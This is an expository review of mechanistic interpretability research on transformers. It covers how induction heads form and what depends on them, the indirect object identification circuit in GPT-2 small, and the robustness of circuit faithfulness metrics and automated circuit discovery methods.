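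If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should improve, and deeper ones might improve sooner. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys.

This is stronger evidence than co-occurrence because the researchers altered one specific requirement of the proposed mechanism and the improvement shifted accordingly. The experiment also counts against the explanation that models learn at this point to combine their layers in general, with induction heads only one of several results. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, but it also improved.

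Smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token, since the change affects every head. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. A bigger model could have additional mechanisms that this experiment would not reveal.

### Removing the heads

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models, at checkpoints throughout training. For each ablation, the researchers ran the model and saved every head's attention pattern. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the attention patterns fixed at their saved values.

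From the start of the window to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning in the attention-only models. Ablating them also tended to reverse the wider changes that occurred during the window. The researchers recorded how the loss on 10,000 individual tokens shifted across the window, and ablating an induction head shifted those losses in roughly the opposite direction.

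Fixing the attention patterns makes these results easier to interpret in attention-only models, because the logits become, apart from a rescaling, the sum of one term for each head and one for the current token. The current token's term does not depend on earlier text, so any in-context learning must come from the heads. However, fixing the patterns also preserves a previous-token head's effect on later attention, so this method cannot measure that head's main contribution to the circuit.

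In models with MLPs, the logits are no longer a simple sum. Ablation can miss an important head that has a backup, and removing an unimportant head might disrupt neurons that had adapted to its usual output. The researchers therefore consider the ablations decisive for small attention-only models, but only suggestive about the main source of in-context learning in small models with MLPs.

Some results did not fit the general pattern. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head also seemed to undo the change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. Removing most of the non-induction heads made in-context learning look better. The researchers suggest that removing them damaged ordinary predictions and left more for the context to contribute.

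### The case for large models

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their larger models, because a full set would have required too much computation. They relied on three further arguments, the first of which used examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also qualified as induction heads when tested on random tokens. The examples were selected, so they show that such heads can do more than literal copying, but not how often they do.

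The next argument is that the mechanism could generalise. If earlier layers represent a word and its translation similarly, the same matching operation could use one to find the other. The last argument is that small and large models go through similar changes at a similar stage of training, so the simplest explanation is that these changes have the same cause.

The authors graded each argument according to how well it supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

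| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys move both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation reduces the gain | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| Some heads match abstract patterns | Not graded | Not graded | Plausibility only |
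| The known mechanism should help | Weak, mechanistic | Not graded | Not graded |
| Small and large models look alike | Not graded | Not graded | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the causal evidence that induction heads contribute to at least some in-context learning as strong in small models, both attention-only models and those with MLPs. For large models, it rates the evidence as medium, based on correlations and the known mechanism.

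Even the correlation is less precise in large models. The researchers had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, with the number of training steps doubling between checkpoints. In four of the six large models, successive checkpoints fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside the window. Two changes could be far apart and still look simultaneous at that spacing. Later research on public models has the same problem. Aoyama and colleagues note that the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to observe the change.

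A shared hidden cause is also harder to rule out in large models, which have many more heads and could form other kinds of composition at the same time as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative, since those other heads might together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads. The one-layer smeared-key result shows that such heads are not needed for a large gain, but large models might use them anyway.

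The in-context learning score can fail to reflect changes in both ability and mechanism. It stayed near 0.4 nats in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models predicted every token better. Most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens of a text, so it lowered the loss similarly at the 50th and 500th tokens, which the score compares. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the score declined during training because predictions of early tokens improved faster than those of later ones.

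The score could therefore stay constant even if other mechanisms took over later in training, so Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the moment of the change than for the end of training. Researchers have since tested this possibility by following individual heads.

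## Why induction heads appear suddenly and what depends on them

Olsson and colleagues did not explain why induction heads form suddenly. Their in-context learning score also combines copying with every other way a model uses its prompt, so they could not use it to tell which abilities depend on the heads. Later researchers studied both problems by intervening in training.

### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

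*What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes experiments on transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. Each training sequence contained an image, its label, another image, its label, and then one of the two images again. The model had to supply the matching label, so for A 0 B 1 A the correct answer was 0. The main experiments used 50 images of handwritten characters and five labels. Each sequence paired images with labels afresh, so memorising the pairs did not help.

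The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 per cent accuracy, and stayed there for a while. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. The model also did well on images and label pairs it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general procedure.

To find out what held the model back, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they replaced chosen activations with ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learned. For example, they could force a second-layer head to attend to the correct label from the start, so the network only had to learn to copy it. They clamped activations rather than weights because networks with different random starting weights store their intermediate results in different directions, which makes a trained layer from one network hard for another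 to use.

The induction circuit can be divided into three subcircuits. The first copies information from the previous token in the first layer, the second matches queries to keys to find the right label, and the third copies that label to the output as a prediction.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
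| Previous-token copying | Matching and output copying | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 |
| Output copying | Previous-token copying and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 |
| Previous-token copying and output copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Output copying | Smooth and exponential |

The network learns output copying smoothly when it learns it alone, and it learns matching alone almost as smoothly. The researchers did not isolate previous-token copying in the same way, but they found that supplying it shortens the abrupt change, which is evidence that it is a separate part. Output copying was the surprising part, because earlier accounts had focused on how the head finds the right token and had treated copying it as easy.

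When the researchers inserted the ideal attention pattern into saved checkpoints from an ordinary run, output copying also seemed to appear abruptly. In ordinary training, a subcircuit improves slowly while the others still work poorly, so its performance can jump later even if it isn't hard to learn.

### Why the parts are slow together

The researchers illustrate this with a toy model, extended from one by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022), in which the parts of a circuit multiply one another. In the simplest version each part is a single number and their product should equal 1:

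loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

rate for a = bc (1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01. Raising a hardly reduces the loss because b and c are still small. If b and c are fixed at 1, the rate becomes 1 − a, which starts at 0.9. The gap between a and 1 then shrinks exponentially, by the same proportion in each unit of time. The table gives the loss when every number that can change starts at 0.1.

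| Time | a, b and c all learn | c fixed at 1 | b and c fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.433 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.495 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.485 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.400 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.170 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.004 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

When all three numbers are trained, the loss falls by about 3 per cent in the first six units of time and by nearly all the rest in the next four. Each number grows throughout, and its growth speeds up the other two, so the loss falls faster without any change from outside the system. If all three started at exactly zero, every rate of change would be zero and learning would never begin. The paper proves that this point is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. Adding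 more factors makes it harder for training to leave the saddle.

The toy model is a product of three numbers, far simpler than a transformer, so it shows only that interacting parts can produce such a curve. The clamping experiments provide the evidence that interacting parts produce it in this circuit.

Clamping also showed why some datasets delay the change. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching but not of output copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed output copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit, so the ordinary loss curve could not show which part was responsible.

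### More heads than the task needs

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing any one of them except the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point. As with other backup components, ablating one head at a time understates what each can do.

The researchers then removed all but one of the second-layer heads. The strongest head solved about 98 per cent of the sequences by itself, and another solved 75 per cent. The heads' contributions add up, so the seven weaker heads together can replace the strongest one.

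A network trained with only one working head in its second layer also learned the task, but its abrupt change came later. The additional heads speed up learning even though the trained network does not need them.

The first layer was also more complex than the standard diagram suggests. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. When the researchers removed all three but held the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent. Removing the other five first-layer heads in the same way reduced it to 34 per cent. Those five affect what the induction heads copy rather than where they attend, and looking at the five heads' own attention patterns would not reveal this.

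### Repetition in the training data

A language model has to learn induction from whatever repetition its training data contain. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that uses batch size and text length to predict when induction heads form in language models. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of training steps before they form by about 23 per cent, but each step uses twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens needed rises by about 55 per cent.

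Whether induction heads form depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of real text, and varied two properties. Frequency was the share of tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. Reliability was how often such a token was followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10 per cent and reliability was 90 per cent, but not when the two figures were swapped, although 9 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. An induction head reduces the loss very little if its predictions are usually wrong, even when tokens recur often.

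Repetition alone was not enough. In fully synthetic data where each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90 per cent. Some of these models showed partial induction on other measures, so the result depends somewhat on how one defines an induction head.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated how much each training text contributed to an induction head in models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense. Removing them slowed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. These texts were spread evenly through training, so the sudden change does not appear to come from a burst of useful data at that point. Replacing the influential texts in one 100-step stretch with influential texts from earlier or later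 in training also worked better than replacing them with random texts.

Induction heads continued to strengthen even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the training texts within the window. The researchers conclude that the heads develop by steady accumulation. This fits the toy model, in which constant pressure produces a long plateau followed by a steep fall. The influential texts increase the pressure, but no particular text triggers the change.

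### Three directions out of nineteen

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar three-part account mathematically. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that receives a list of labeled items and must give the label of one of them. If the weights start at zero, each step uses the average over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction, then training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. They call the distance along each direction a pseudo-parameter, which can involve many individual weights.

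Only three of the 19 grew large in their experiments: one for attending to the previous token, one for matching and one for output copying. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, but slightly sooner.

Under some further assumptions, they proved that the three always emerge in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Output copying comes first because, even with untrained attention, the second layer averages everything in the list. This average contains some of the correct label, so passing it on reduces the loss. Matching comes next, since an untrained first layer already gives each label a faint trace of its item. Once both are in place, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous token, and it soon does. This order resembles what happens during the plateau in the image task,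 when the model already outputs the labels in the sequence but cannot identify the correct one.

For long lists in Muşat and colleagues' model, the time until the induction head forms grows with the square of the number of pairs. But Aoyama and colleagues found that longer texts reduce the number of training steps needed. They suggest that longer texts speed up learning by providing more tokens and more repetition at each step, but also slow it down by adding distractors. Muşat and colleagues' model already averages over all possible data at every step, so a longer list adds distractors without adding data.

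### Tasks with several abrupt changes

Copying is enough for these tasks because the answer is always in the prompt. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a setting where copying is not enough. They defined three tasks that labelled the same items differently. The model saw four examples from one task, followed by an item that was not among them. It had to infer the task from the examples and recall the item's label for that task.

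A two-layer model with one head per layer went through three plateaus:

| Accuracy | What the model uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40 per cent | Only the final item, with no help from the examples |
| About 75 per cent | The final item and the labels in the examples |
| 100 per cent | Each example's item together with its label |

A model can rule out some answers using the labels alone. Suppose there are two tasks and nine items, and no two items share a label within a task. The final item has one possible label under each task. If one of these labels appears in the examples, the answer must be the other. With four examples drawn from the eight remaining items, this happens half the time. The model can then identify the answer in half the cases and must guess between two labels in the rest, which gives an accuracy of 75 per cent.

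The attention patterns changed sharply at each jump in accuracy. To reach 100 per cent accuracy, the model learned to combine each label with the item before it in the first layer, as a previous-token head does. Part of the induction circuit therefore helped the model solve a task that it could not solve by copying.

With several heads in each layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, although the attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly. Different heads could specialise in parallel, which hid the separate jumps.

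### Function-vector heads

People often use language models for tasks like those that Minegishi and colleagues studied. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model should answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, follow earlier work in calling such tasks abstractive. In an extractive task, the model has to pick the answer out of the prompt.

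Todd and colleagues (2024) identified attention heads that seem to represent the task a prompt demonstrates. They averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and inserted the average into a prompt whose examples had scrambled answers. If the correct answer became more likely, the head's output contained information about the task. The sum of the most effective heads' average outputs, called a function vector, can make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples.

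Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads. According to a summary by Şahin and colleagues, function-vector heads had a larger causal effect on accuracy in tasks with worked examples. Induction heads strongly affected the difference in loss between early and late tokens, the kind of measure Olsson and colleagues used, but this difference did not predict performance on the tasks well.

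Yin and Steinhardt also found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores later turned into other heads that contributed to in-context learning. It was therefore still possible that a model has to form induction heads first, even if it ends up relying on other heads. The evidence was correlational, so testing this possibility required a model that had learned with much less induction.

### Training with less incentive to copy

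Şahin and colleagues trained such a model with a method they named HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, including its repetitions, but the loss excludes any token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, so training does not reward the model for predicting those repetitions. In A B C A B C, the loss excludes the second B because A B has already occurred, and the second C because B C has. It still includes the second A, because C A is new.

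The researchers had first tried more direct methods. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy from a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of each induction head as it formed, a smaller model formed about three times as many as usual. Copying was still useful to the model after particular heads were removed, so it learned other ways to copy.

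They then trained two models with one billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, whose loss ignored 31.7 per cent of the tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. One of its heads had a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads. The HAPAX model's prefix-matching heads also strengthened gradually instead of all at once.

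Having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause this. In a control run, the loss excluded the same number of tokens, selected at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model continued repeated sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model.

The researchers then tested both fully trained models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt.

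| Average accuracy | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen freely | 20.6 per cent | 19.5 per cent |
| Correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 per cent | 22.1 per cent |

Keeping the answer out of the examples matters because some of these tasks have only a few possible answers. The task of naming the instrument a musician plays has four. A model could otherwise score well on it by repeating an answer from the examples without working out the task.

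But this test also puts a model that tends to copy at a disadvantage. When the task is to classify a passage as positive or negative, leaving out the correct answer means that all five examples give the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy on that task fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4 to 36.8 per cent. Part of the HAPAX model's advantage therefore comes from being less affected by misleading examples.

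The comparison is cleaner on tasks whose answers seldom repeat. With freely chosen examples, the HAPAX model named 42.3 per cent of capital cities correctly, compared with 29.6 per cent for the ordinary model, and formed 78.2 per cent of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3 per cent. It was worse at putting whole words into capital letters, scoring 59.0 per cent against 78.2 per cent. Both models were poor at many of the other tasks, including translation, so these results may not extend to abilities that appear only in much larger models.

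When the correct answer was missing from the examples, the two models began to improve at similar times. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them reduced its accuracy. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. When the answer was missing, average accuracy was 30.3 per cent for the HAPAX model and 18.4 per cent for the ordinarily trained one. Two further pairs of one-billion-parameter runs showed the same general pattern.

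A stronger version of the suppression, in which the loss also ignored repetitions of similar tokens, did more harm. It excluded 52.5 per cent of all tokens. Repetition accuracy was 89 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 12.8 per cent with the answers kept out. The researchers deliberately defined similarity broadly, so this version probably also excluded many tokens that had nothing to do with copying.

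### What survives of the 2022 hypothesis

The evidence still links the abrupt change to copying. When Şahin and colleagues removed most of the incentive to copy, the sudden improvement in the difference between early and late loss disappeared. It also disappeared in the ordinary model when they measured only tokens that induction could not predict. So induction heads are still a good explanation of the bump in the loss curve and of most of the gain that Olsson and colleagues measured.

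The HAPAX models learned to infer tasks from examples without the abrupt change and with much weaker copying. The broader idea that this change marks the beginning of in-context learning in general therefore does not hold for the tasks tested here. The models still had some heads that matched prefixes, so the experiment does not show that a model could infer tasks without any induction.

Some experiments on ordinary models seem to show that in-context learning depends on induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that removing the texts that promote induction heads also weakens in-context learning, and that duplicating those texts strengthens it. But the paper measures in-context learning by comparing the loss on late and early tokens, which probably reflects mainly copying. The paper also cites Crosbie and Shutova (2025), who found that ablating induction heads in trained models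 made the models worse at learning from examples.

That finding is compatible with the HAPAX results, because one trained model can rely on a component that another learns to do without. In the ordinary one-billion-parameter model, ablating two previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero, while the same kind of ablation did less damage to the HAPAX model. Ordinary training seems to make the model depend on a few heads that repetition has already made useful.

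### In-context learning can fade

A model that has learned to use its context can lose that ability with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on image-labelling sequences in which the model could either read the label from the context or memorise which label belonged to each image. In-context learning appeared first, but memorised answers later replaced it while the training loss continued to fall. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* was partly an attempt to understand this disappearance, but its task could not reproduce it because the labels changed in every sequence, leaving no fixed image-label pairs to memorise.

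The change was milder in the ordinary language models that Şahin and colleagues trained. The prefix-matching scores of many heads peaked early and then declined, but in two of the runs the models kept nearly all the benefit they had gained from earlier text. In those runs, the loss advantage of late tokens over early ones reached 0.45 nats, fell slightly and then held at about 0.42 for the rest of training.

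## The circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name

An induction head raises the probability of whatever followed an earlier copy of the current word. In some sentences, though, a model has to avoid predicting a name that has just occurred twice. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, does this. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and the circuit they found contains 26 of those 144 heads.

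They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured

logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name

Across 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.56, so the model typically gave the correct name about 35 times the probability of the repeated one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). It preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of sentences. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does this with a simple procedure, in which it finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

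### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards, at each stage looking for heads that directly affect the parts they had already found. Ordinary activation patching cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference directly and another 2 by changing where a later head attends. Replacing its output everywhere lowers the logit difference by 3, and that total doesn't show that the effect took two routes.

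They developed path patching to measure one route at a time. It uses a second sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". To test the path from one head (the sender) to another component (the receiver), they took three steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its activation from the altered sentence and hold every other head at its original activation. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
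3. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the saved value, and let everything after it respond normally.

The drop in the logit difference measures how important the path is. If the receiver is the output, the head in the made-up example scores 1, because step 2 holds the later head fixed.

The table lists the heads they found, in roughly the order the model uses them. Each number gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero.

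| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from "to" to the second "John", and turn the name movers away from "John" |
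| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly contribute when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the name movers first. On average, these heads put 59 per cent of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. Studying only these heads would show that they copy names, but not why they copy "Mary" rather than "John".

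Using path patching, the researchers identified four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, that strongly affect the name movers' queries. When they replaced these heads' influence on the queries with values from the three-name sentence, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, but position has the larger effect. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, to give "When John and Mary went to the store, John...", moves the earlier "John" without changing which name repeats. With outputs from that sentence, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions lowered it only to 2.45.

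The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with the ones they produce on sentences with altered positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8 per cent of the effect. The circuit therefore uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the earlier "John". On repeated text, these heads instead promote the word they attend to, which here would be "went". Tests on repeated text would not have revealed their use as pointers, and the researchers did not work out how the heads produce the pointer.

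It is less clear why the model has negative name movers, which attend to the same name as the name movers but reliably lower its logit. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that this is a form of hedging that limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

### Why removing one class of heads misleads

Removing all three name movers, the heads thought to write the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the correct name to the output. The two negative name movers lowered that name's logit less than before, and one began to raise it.

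Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest newly active heads that belonged to no other class and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two favour the repeated name. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, may have led the model to develop backups, but they did not test this.

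Ablating the name movers alone makes them look unimportant, as in the earlier example where either of two heads is enough. Path patching from a name mover to the output correctly measures the name mover's effect in normal operation because it holds the backup heads fixed, but it doesn't reveal that the backup heads exist.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of such surprises, Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the whole circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the same measure when every head outside the circuit is replaced by its average output over three-name sentences.

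**Faithfulness** requires the circuit's logit difference, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was about 3.10, a gap of 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

This criterion alone would favour the wrong circuit. A simpler circuit, with only 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of just 0.1. Leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely can improve a circuit's score even though the circuit then describes the model less accurately.

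**Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to have similar average logit differences after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Without the three name movers, the full model keeps about 95 per cent of its logit difference, but the 13-head circuit has no heads left to copy names. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps between circuit and model, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

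**Minimality** requires that for every head in the circuit there is a set K of other heads such that removing the head after K changes the score. Backup heads can therefore pass, although they matter only once the name movers have been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient, since the smallest effects were around 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

These tests don't cover the MLPs, which the researchers left in place throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

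Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about John's gift, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced errors to 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

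### What the 87 per cent depends on

The faithfulness score depends on choices about how to run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same choices. They then tested the name circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
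| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every word, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Take the average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The test that best matches the original claim ablates connections and distinguishes between word positions. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100 per cent, meaning that it favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

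An invented example with two sentences shows why the order of averaging matters. The full model's logit difference is 4 on the first sentence and 0.5 on the second, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues would average the logit differences first, getting 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, which gives 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. The circuit doesn't match the model closely on either sentence, despite the figure of 89 per cent. In the real data, the scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit fits the average much better than it fits particular cases.

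Some of these choices have a right answer. For instance, if a circuit consists of connections, researchers should ablate connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing heads' outputs with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name belongs at the end, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Setting the outputs to zero destroys that information, so the circuit would also need the parts that determine that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only once researchers have also specified the ablation.

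Formal tests give a similarly mixed verdict. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three demanding ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, what remains should perform in a way unrelated to the full model's performance.
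- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one added at random.

The name circuit failed all three tests, which were equivalence, independence and minimality. Two circuits that engineers had written into a model by hand passed all three, so a circuit can pass them, and the induction circuit in a small model passed independence and minimality. The equivalence test is severe because it measures how often the full model scores higher than the circuit, not by how much. A circuit that recovered 99 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt would therefore fail it.

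In a less demanding comparison, the name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model. This is strong evidence that it contains connections the task needs, since a large random circuit can fail by missing just a few of them. But the name circuit is neither exact nor as small as it could be. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 per cent of its connections with little loss of faithfulness.

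### Letting an algorithm find the circuit

Tracing 26 heads by hand took a lot of work, and larger models have far more connections to check. Pythia-410M, an openly available model, has 80,581 connections between its heads and MLPs. Automated methods search for circuits in three main ways.

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the full network and works back from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from an altered prompt and measures how much this increases the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. A higher threshold gives a smaller and less faithful circuit.

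Attribution methods replace these separate experiments with an estimate. The gradient gives the slope of the model's score with respect to the activation on each connection, and

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × slope

One calculation gives the slopes for all connections at once, but a slope describes only small changes. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 whenever a connection carries at least 1, and falls in proportion below that. The connection carries 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, so replacing the original value with the altered one lowers the logit difference by 4. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages slopes taken at points between the two prompts. In this example, the slope is 0 for half the way and 4 for the other half, so the average is 2. Multiplying that by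 the change of −2 in the connection gives the correct estimate of −4.

The remaining approach finds the circuit by training. It attaches an adjustable weight to each connection and uses gradient descent to switch off as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. But a good average on the benchmark does not guarantee good results on a new task. On a copying task, the same paper found that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the highest-ranked ones may not form a route from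 input to output.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG to find name circuits in an ordinary model and in one trained adversarially, that is, on inputs designed to fool it.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85 per cent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
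| 90 per cent | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 per cent | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70 per cent, the ordinary model seems to have the simpler mechanism, but at 95 per cent its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. The size of a circuit therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

Searching for a subgraph that scores well can also produce one that the model does not use. *Weight Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that some circuits pruned from such models achieved a low loss on a nonsensical task. In others, components had different roles than in the full model.

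In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) place this in a wider pattern, noting that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as Shi and colleagues did when they compared circuits with random ones.

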